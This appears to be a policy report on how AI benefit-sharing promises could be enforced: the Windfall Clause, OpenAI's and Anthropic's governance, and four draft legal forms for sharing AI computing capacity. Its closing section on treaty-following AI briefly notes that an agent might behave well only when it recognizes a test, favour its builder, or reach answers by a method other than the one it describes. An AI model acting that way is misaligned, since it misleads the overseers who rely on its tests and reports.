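The company would give away about 10.5% of its profits. If world output were $120 trillion, it would make $2.4 trillion in profit and owe about $251 billion, nearly all of it from the highest bracket its profits reach. At half that profit, it would owe only about $11 billion.

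The Windfall Clause creates a duty of result with a formula that an accountant could apply, which makes it more precise than any of the treaty drafts. Its closest precedent is the SMTA2, but vaccine makers sign that contract because they need viruses, and a company gets nothing comparable for signing a Windfall Clause. No leading AI developer is known to have signed one.

O'Keefe and colleagues also address whether a company's directors may lawfully promise so much of their shareholders' money. American courts generally defer to directors' business judgment, including on charitable gifts, and judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. For a hypothetical company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the paper's estimate of the promise's expected cost is about $650 million in present value. Discounting at the paper's 10% rate from 2060 to 2019 gives closer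 to $980 million, but the argument would be the same. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave $447 million that year.

The paper compares the Windfall Clause with the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion before tax. They would have been absurdly generous pay if the board had foreseen this, but they were reasonable at the time. The comparison is a good argument that a company is allowed to sign a Windfall Clause, but it does not establish that anyone could make the company pay.

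*The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, finds several obstacles to enforcement in English law. Courts do not order a party to carry out a promise for which it received nothing in return, even if the promise is in a formal deed. They can award damages, but they disregard losses that are too speculative. If a developer sold its most promising technology to an outside company a year before the technology became hugely profitable, a judge might consider the lost donations too uncertain to count. The judge would not usually undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith, so the developer could keep the sale price and owe little.

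The claim would be easier to enforce once the profits had arrived, because the formula would then produce a definite debt. It is weaker before the windfall, when the company can still move the technology or the profits elsewhere. The essay recommends giving the company something in return for its promise, appointing experts in advance to value any loss, and possibly promising a special class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order the delivery of shares that a claimant cannot buy elsewhere. None of these solutions is certain to work, and a court might treat terms imposing enormous damages as a penalty and strike them down.

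A company with a windfall could also afford an extraordinary legal defence. In a 2020 critique, *jan leike on the windfall clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike argued that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for that year alone. His figure assumes a much steeper clause than the brackets above, under which the company would owe about $2 trillion if world output were $120 trillion. Avoiding that bill would still justify hiring every specialist in the field.

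O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use loopholes or refuse to pay, and think careful drafting could solve only part of the problem. They accept that taxation might be better overall, but prefer to start with the clause because it needs the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and because it can send money abroad, which most taxes do not. They have not settled who would distribute the money, so the clause does not yet have a definite claimant.

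### OpenAI's charter, profit cap and restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its founding documents dedicated it to developing AI for the public benefit. Its 2018 charter added that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Courts can normally enforce a fiduciary duty, but the charter is a statement of principles and gives no person or country the right to sue.

The profit cap was more concrete. In 2019 OpenAI created a company to raise money from investors and limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. An investor who contributed $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the caps would go to OpenAI's non-profit. If AI had produced the enormous profits that the Windfall Clause was designed for, the non-profit would have received most of them.

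OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more if their value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation is better off under this arrangement if OpenAI is very successful but not enormously profitable, because OpenAI's profits might never have reached the caps. If the profits are enormous, the foundation will get a much smaller share than it would have before. OpenAI had a strong reason to make the change, because the investment group SoftBank could have cut a planned investment by $10 billion if the restructuring had failed.

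The 1994 Agreement on seabed mining is the closest precedent for the replacement of OpenAI's profit cap. In both cases, the people whose money or participation the project needed objected to an exact promise, and the parties replaced it before it fell due. Developing states took part in the seabed negotiations, but the future beneficiaries of OpenAI's cap were represented only by two American state officials.

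Those officials were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and they can ask a court to stop a charity from diverting its assets or to remove its directors. Both reviewed the restructuring and agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions, including these:

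- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general in advance of major changes to its governance.

These conditions protect the foundation's control, but none requires OpenAI to give any country access to its models or a share of its income. The foundation has announced it will spend $25 billion, initially on health and making society more resilient to AI, but it chooses the recipients and the timing. If the foundation neglected countries outside the United States, a foreign government would have to persuade an official elected by the voters of Delaware or California to act.

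Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original mission himself. Private citizens usually cannot sue over how a charity uses its assets, although courts sometimes make exceptions for people with a special interest. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, argued that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. California's attorney general declined to join him. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before trial, but she later let his case go to a jury. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that the jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026.

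The verdict went against one donor and does not limit what the attorneys general may do. But Musk lost even though he had founded the organization, funded it and kept years of correspondence with its leaders, and a developing country without those advantages would have an even harder case.

### Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires its directors to balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Under the same law, an outsider's interest in the public benefit does not give the directors a duty to that person.

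Only shareholders can sue over the balance. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Listing would therefore let a charity or a small state sue by buying $2 million of shares. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have made. A board that sold access at market prices and spent the profits on research could easily meet this standard.

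A prospectus does not change who can enforce a company's mission. Investors may claim compensation if it misleads them, but a country that hoped for cheaper access has made no investment to be compensated for. Anthropic has an additional safeguard in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. This gives the trustees some control, but it still leaves them to decide what benefiting humanity requires.

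Google DeepMind's mission, as Dennis and colleagues quote it, is to "ensure AI benefits everyone". It has even less legal force than a mission written into a benefit corporation's charter. A company can also give up benefit-corporation status, as Musk's AI company, xAI, did in 2024.

| Question | Windfall Clause | OpenAI since 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The company that signs | The foundation and the company's directors | The directors |
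| What must they deliver? | A rising share of very large profits | Charitable use of the foundation's assets, and safety decisions that follow the mission | A balance between humanity's benefit and other interests |
| What triggers it? | Profits above 0.1% of world output | It applies at all times | It applies at all times |
| Who may claim? | The other party to the contract, not yet chosen | Mainly two attorneys general | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
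| What forum and remedy? | A court or agreed experts, with damages or payment of the debt | A court, which can block a transaction or remove the foundation's directors | A Delaware court, which defers to reasonable decisions |
| How can a holder get out? | Sell the technology early or move the profits | Renegotiate with the attorneys general | Amend its charter |
| Closest precedent | The SMTA2 | The 1994 Agreement | A duty of effort like Article IV, judged mainly by the holder |

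### Why the benefit clauses are looser than the limits

Most of these authors give reasons for leaving benefits vague. Miotti offers his treaty as a template, and in its preamble the benefits of advanced AI are expected to come once safety is more certain. If Anyone Builds It explains that its authors are not experts in international law, that negotiators would settle many details in annexes, and that the subject might be split among several treaties. Belfield expects institutions to develop gradually, as the IAEA's inspections did, and thinks it is too early for governments to commit themselves. Dennis and colleagues want to hear from the recipients first. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think philosophers should establish what people are owed before others decide how to deliver it.

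These are sensible reasons, especially for a technology that changes so quickly. A treaty that had promised every country a fixed number of 2023 chips would already be outdated. But the same authors proposed exact limits despite the uncertainty. *If Anyone Builds It* would require inspection of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and would give states 120 days to declare their clusters. The authors describe many of their numbers as guesses that need further study, and include them to make the proposal concrete.

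The drafters could have treated benefits the same way. For example, a treaty could reserve 5% of the computing capacity in supervised data centres for developing countries and let a review conference change the figure. The amount reserved would grow with the industry, as WHO's share of vaccine production has. The drafters more likely treated benefits differently because their main aim is to prevent a catastrophe, and they regard benefits mostly as a way of getting states to join. A vague promise therefore puts that aim at risk, since a state that doubts it will receive anything has less reason to accept the inspections.

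## One promise of AI access written in four legal forms

Drafters can write an exact benefit clause for frontier AI, and its legal form largely determines what it is worth when something goes wrong. Suppose developers must give hospitals, tax offices and other public institutions in non-holder states hosted access to their models, and each developer sets aside 2% of its computing capacity for running models. This example and the four drafts below were written for this report, and the 2% figure is arbitrary.

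Capacity here means the computers that answer users' requests, whether the developer owns or rents them, but not those that train new models. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so capacity can be measured in tokens per day. If a developer in Norland can process 500 trillion tokens a day, its 2% is 10 trillion, enough for 10 million nurses and clerks to use a million each a day.

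### The four drafts

**A general undertaking between states** could read: "Parties in a position to do so undertake to facilitate the fullest possible access to frontier AI models for public institutions of other Parties, with the aim of providing 2% of the capacity that runs them."

**An exact treaty duty with an international operator.** "Each hour, each Party shall deliver to the Access Agency 2% of the capacity on which developers in its territory run AI models. The Agency shall divide this capacity among public institutions in eligible states. It may bring any shortfall before the Tribunal, which may order delivery or compensation."

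**A standard contract with each developer.** "The Developer shall give the Agency, in every hour and ahead of other customers, 2% of the capacity on which it and its affiliates run AI models. It shall not transfer that capacity to anyone who has not signed this contract. Disputes shall go to binding arbitration, and the arbitrators may issue emergency orders." A developer must sign to get an operating licence, a supply of chips or access to a market.

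**Capacity handed over in advance.** "Before selling a new frontier model, the Developer shall install a sealed copy on computers that the Trustee owns outside the holder state, and shall supply computers with capacity equal to 2% of its own. The Trustee shall run the model for public institutions in eligible states and shall not release the weights."

The second draft uses "deliver" because judges might read a duty to "ensure" delivery as requiring only an effort to deliver, as they did when they interpreted the duties of states that sponsor seabed miners. The table shows what Sudland, or a body acting for it, could claim in four events.

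| Event | General undertaking | Exact treaty duty | Contract | Capacity in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal on security grounds | Sudland can protest at a review conference | The Agency can sue Norland, subject to any security exception | The Agency can make the developer seek a licence and deliver later | The Trustee keeps running the model it has |
| Shortage of capacity | Nobody can claim an amount | The Agency can claim 2% of what remains from Norland | The Agency can claim 2% of what remains from the developer, ahead of other customers | The Trustee keeps its computers but cannot claim more |
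| Merger or restructuring | Norland's duty is unchanged | Norland still owes 2%, but only of capacity in its territory | The Agency can claim from affiliates' capacity and object to a transfer | The Trustee keeps what it has, and the next model depends on the new owner |
| Norland's exit | Nothing after the notice period | The Agency can claim for shortfalls before the exit | The contract continues, but Norland can repeal its own licence condition | The Trustee keeps an ageing model |

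### A refusal on security grounds

Under the general undertaking, Norland can say that the "fullest possible" access excludes models it considers dangerous. The exact treaty duty makes such a refusal harder because the government that blocks access is also the one that owes access. Norland would almost certainly insist on a security exception, and judges might then have to assess a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. When the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, its letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters are confidential and that the Commerce Department had regularly used them to restrict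 sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A workable exception would require Norland to show the judges its reasons in confidence by a deadline, and would lapse if Norland missed the deadline.

Under the contract, the developer would plead force majeure, which in WHO's first influenza contracts covers acts of government. The Agency could still require the developer to apply for a licence and make up the lost capacity later, but the Agency would have no time to prevent the interruption. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 pm and announced the withdrawal the same day. Customers who used the models through another company's cloud had no protection either. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

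The Agency would do better to get permission before the contract starts. Mayer Brown reports that when the Commerce Department let trusted partners use one of the models again, it also exempted their foreign employees from the licence requirement. A government can therefore exempt a named organization. It also has a commercial reason to do so. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology-industry source warned that foreign customers will hesitate to commit to American AI if they think Washington could disable it. The American programme for exporting complete AI systems to allies offers participants faster licence reviews, but these can still end in refusal.

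The Trustee could keep running its copy because neither Norland nor the developer controls the computers. Norland could still block the next model, and might claim legal authority over chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule in effect since 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers a later change in how a data centre uses its chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says the rule is meant to stop buyers getting round chip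 restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users with American headquarters. A Trustee in Brazil would need a licence that an American company there might not, because the Trustee would be independent of the United States. The rule abolished a specific export control on model weights, which would make the Trustee's task easier. But the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without relying on that control, so it could presumably restrict a sealed copy the same way.

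### A shortage of computing capacity

A percentage and a fixed quantity give the same result at signing and then diverge. The table compares the 2% share with a fixed 10 trillion tokens a day. The last column shows a compromise, the larger of 2% of capacity and 8 trillion tokens, capped at 3% of capacity. All amounts are in trillions of tokens a day.

| Situation | Developer's capacity | 2% share | Fixed quantity | Compromise |
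|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 500 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A power failure closes two-fifths of the computers | 300 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| A new model needs three times as much computing per token | 167 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| The developer doubles its computers | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

After the power failure, the share gives public institutions 40% less than before. If their staff cannot reduce their use, 4 million of the 10 million lose access. Under the fixed quantity, all 10 million keep access, and the developer's other customers lose only slightly more than under the share. Those customers normally receive 490 trillion tokens. They would get 294 trillion under the share (40% less) and 290 trillion under the fixed quantity (40.8% less).

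If a new model needs more computing, the fixed quantity of 10 trillion tokens would rise to 6% of capacity, and the developer might delay offering the model to public institutions or argue that it could not meet the obligation. If capacity grows, the same quantity would fall to 1%. The compromise gives hospitals some protection in a shortage and a share of the growth, while limiting the developer's losses. However, because of the cap, hospitals could not rely on 8 trillion tokens in a severe shortage.

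A shortage can also result from a rise in demand. If paying customers want 800 trillion tokens a day and the developer can still process only 500 trillion, both formulas entitle the Agency to 10 trillion. The developer is more tempted to break the promise, because it could sell those tokens at a higher price.

Priority then matters as much as quantity. In pandemic influenza, WHO's percentage claims exist alongside other buyers' fixed orders. For example, European Pharmaceutical Review's *GSK to supply Europe with 85mn pandemic flu vaccines* reports that the European Commission reserved 85 million doses from GSK. Suppose the AI developer has similarly promised companies 400 trillion tokens a day. If its capacity falls to 300 trillion, those orders alone exceed it. The contract therefore puts the Agency first, unlike the general undertaking. Under the exact treaty duty, Norland would need a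 domestic law allowing it to take the capacity from its developers.

Another approach is to reserve particular facilities. The UK Health Security Agency's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity* (2023), signed with Seqirus that August, reserves vaccine manufacturing capacity for a pandemic. The Trustee would go further and own its computers, so a power failure in Norland would not affect it. But a failure at its own site could cut off everyone it serves, and it would have no claim on the developer's other computers. A more demanding model would also reduce the number of tokens its computers could process.

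### A merger or restructuring of the developer

If two Norland companies merge, Norland's duty under the exact treaty stays the same. If the new company moves its computers to Westland, which has not joined the treaty, the 2% applies only to what remains in Norland. Basing the duty on headquarters location would not solve this, since a company can move its headquarters too. The general undertaking also survives a merger, but it never entitled Sudland to a particular amount.

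The contract has to cover less visible changes in who holds the computers. The company that survives a merger usually inherits the old company's contracts, but someone who buys only the old company's computers usually does not. If the developer moved computers that process 400 trillion of its 500 trillion daily tokens to a sister company, then without the contract's reference to affiliates it would owe 2% of the remaining 100 trillion, or 2 trillion tokens a day instead of 10 trillion.

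The ban on transfers to non-signatories is adapted from WHO's model influenza contract, which normally lets a company pass virus material only to others who have signed a contract with WHO. That contract has no clause on a company's successors. A closer precedent is the standard contract of the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, under which plant breeders receive seeds and other plant material and share some of the benefits. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the contract's terms also bind each later recipient.

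Negotiators trying to revise the Plant Treaty contract could not agree on what "affiliate" meant, and debated what should happen when a company sells its rights, according to Down To Earth's *Ground prepared for important discussions but no final agreement yet*. The term would be at least as hard to define for AI, because a cloud company may own the computers, hold shares in the developer and sell access to its models without controlling the developer. It would be safer to define the duty by which computers run the developer's models than by who owns its shares.

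The Trustee would keep its computers and its copy of the model. It would need a permanent licence to use the weights, because otherwise the buyer of a bankrupt developer might demand them back. The buyer would have to supply the next model only if it had taken over the duty to do so.

### The holder state's exit

Norland could leave the general undertaking after giving notice, and Sudland could then claim nothing further. Under the exact treaty duty, the Agency could still claim for shortfalls from before Norland's withdrawal, provided the treaty preserved the Tribunal's jurisdiction over them.

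*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a four-month notice period for an agreement that caps the computing used to train a model. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so signatories would have time to respond if a rival outside the agreement began to catch up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. It would give a hospital very little time to retrain its staff and connect its records to another supplier's model. However, a treaty could release Norland from the limits after four months and still require it to provide access for another year.

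Even without the exit clause, a state might be able to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal provision only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state may also invoke an unforeseen change of circumstances, but only if the change removes an essential basis of the state's consent and radically transforms the duties still to be performed. Finke suggests this ground might apply to an AI limit if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. It would be harder to argue that such a rival had transformed a duty to share 2% of capacity.

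The contract would survive Norland's exit, as the influenza contracts have survived the American exit from WHO. Its practical strength depends on who controls the condition that made the developer sign. If Norland's own operating licence required the developer to sign, Norland could repeal that requirement as soon as it left. It could not remove the incentive if the developer had signed to get chips from Taiwan or to sell in the European Union.

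After an exit, the Trustee could keep running its last model. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries kept progressing at the same pace, the best Chinese models would catch up with an American model without updates after about seven months. Sudland might then prefer a new supplier, although it would still have the Trustee's computers.

### What the precedents do not settle

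Models become outdated within months, so a contract that named one could be obsolete before most hospitals had started using it. A better promise would cover the best model the developer sells to the general public, from the day it goes on sale. It would also need a rule for models sold only to selected customers, or the developer could keep its best products out of the promise. The parties should not count on renegotiation to keep the terms current. The Plant Treaty's members spent 12 years trying to improve its benefit-sharing system and failed to agree in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025).

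Holders can also switch off hosted access remotely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an alternative in which the developer transfers a model to a licensed organization in another state, which then gives local users access. The developer could then no longer cut off access by technical means, though its government could still revoke the licence. The proposal is for states in an American-led partnership, and it would require security strong enough to resist espionage by other states. The Trustee would need the same protection, which would be expensive and limit the countries where it could operate.

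Delivery must also be measurable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development. It mainly covers detecting forbidden computing, whereas the Agency would have to detect a shortfall in promised computing. The Agency would need to know the developer's total capacity, which the developer might understate by labelling some computers as training equipment. To protect trade secrets, an auditor could inspect the records and publish only the percentage.

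The drafts measure capacity every hour. If the contract required only a monthly average of 2%, the developer could provide most of it while Sudland's offices were closed. Counting tokens also would not show whether the developer answered public institutions more slowly or gave them a weaker version of the model, so the Agency could open ordinary paying accounts to compare the service.

Sudland might benefit little even if a developer delivered everything it promised. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international partnership to spread access to AI but questioned whether countries without the necessary infrastructure and training could use it. If public institutions used only 4 trillion of their 10 trillion tokens a day, nobody could save the other 6 trillion for later. If the contract allowed resale, the Agency could sell the unused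 capacity and spend the money on internet connections and training.

Some capabilities are too dangerous to share. Ho and colleagues expected the military and other harmful uses of general-purpose AI to limit what their partnership could distribute. Nuclear suppliers have faced a similar risk that help with civil nuclear programmes would aid weapons programmes. A promise of access could be limited to the version of a model that has safeguards for public use. If Norland considered even that version too dangerous, it would have to name the dangerous capability and give access to the best model without it.

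The exception would still need a standard for judging safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks (methods of bypassing its safeguards), so a government that demanded perfect resistance could refuse every model. A fairer test would be whether sharing the model adds to the danger from models anyone can already use, but judges would need technical experts to apply it.

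### Aids to enforcement and their weaknesses

**Third-party rights** would let someone other than the two signatories enforce the contract. Under the Plant Treaty, FAO acts as a "third party beneficiary" and can start proceedings on behalf of the benefit-sharing system. According to FAO's report to the treaty's governing body, any person or organization can send FAO information about a possible breach. In November 2025, it received a letter from Oxfam and ProSpecieRara, a Swiss foundation that conserves traditional crops, about patents that might restrict the use of shared seeds.

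The right to bring a claim is worth little if its holder does not use it. Down To Earth's *At a crossroads of sovereignty and science* calls FAO's role "toothless" and objects that proposed confidentiality rules would make it harder for farmers' groups to demand transparency. An AI contract could let each recipient state sue if the Agency did nothing for 30 days. Developers would object that dozens of governments might then bring the same claim against them, so the contract would need to combine such claims into one case.

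In **escrow**, a neutral party holds something valuable and releases it when a stated event occurs. Software customers already use it to obtain a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI developer could deposit encrypted weights, and the escrow agent could release them to the Trustee after 30 days without access. The Trustee would not need to run the model before then, so a developer might accept this more readily than the fourth draft.

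But export controls could prevent the deposit or release of the weights, and a dispute over whether the developer had a valid excuse could delay their release for months. The agent would also be an attractive target for thieves. Even after a successful release, Sudland would have a model without updates and would still need computers to run it.

**A bond** is money the developer leaves with a bank, which pays it to the Agency if delivery stops. If a million tokens cost $1, replacing 10 trillion a day would cost $10 million a day, and a bond covering 90 days would be $900 million. If a shortage tripled the price, the bond would cover only 30 days. In a severe shortage, there might be no capacity to buy at any price.

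A badly designed bond can make a breach profitable. If it pays $10 million a day while the developer can sell the same tokens for $30 million, the developer gains $20 million a day by breaking its promise. The daily payment should therefore track the tokens' market price, plus a penalty. Smaller developers might be unable to afford the deposit. The bank should be outside Norland so that Norland's government cannot block payment.

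**Automatic suspension** would release non-holders from some of their own duties when delivery stopped. This would avoid a problem in the NPT, where a state that has not received its benefits still owes restraint to every other party. An AI treaty could provide that Sudland's duty to admit inspectors to its data centres lapses after 60 days without AI access.

This would be risky for other states, which would lose the protection of the inspections. A government that wanted to build a dangerous model might also provoke a dispute to escape its duties. And if Sudland had no prospect of building one, Norland would have little to fear from the suspension. It would be safer for Sudland to suspend tax exemptions, licence fees or access to its market for Norland's developers, leaving the safety rules in place.

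Finke mentions a stronger option from other proposals, in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Non-holders could in principle receive keys too, but Norland would be unlikely to let another state stop its whole AI industry over a dispute about 2% of capacity.

**Treaty-following AI** would build the promise into the software that carries it out. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that obey their users' instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. It suggests such agents could make benefit-sharing promises "nearly irrevocable".

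Before acting, an agent would look for treaty provisions that its plan might breach, compare possible interpretations and, if necessary, consult the rulings of an arbitral body. It would then estimate the probability of a breach and refuse to act if that probability exceeded an agreed limit. In the example, an agent that assigned the developer's computers to customers would refuse an instruction to give the Agency's 2% to someone else.

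Some evidence suggests that AI can do the legal work. In one experiment, AI-written submissions to a 2025 international law student competition received average to superior scores, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organization. Newer models are likely to do better.

It is harder to know whether an agent is really following the treaty. The article reports tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary law but did not use that method to reach their answers. An agent might also behave well only when it recognized a test, or favour the company or government that built it. Publishing its instructions would help, but the parties would still have to check that the agent in use had the same instructions and had not changed since the last inspection.

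The proposal also focuses on agents that states deploy, but the computers in this example belong to a company or its cloud provider. An agent that refuses forbidden actions might protect existing access, but it would not make the developer buy more computers when the Agency's share was due to grow. Norland could also order the developer to replace the agent, or have an engineer disconnect the Agency by hand.
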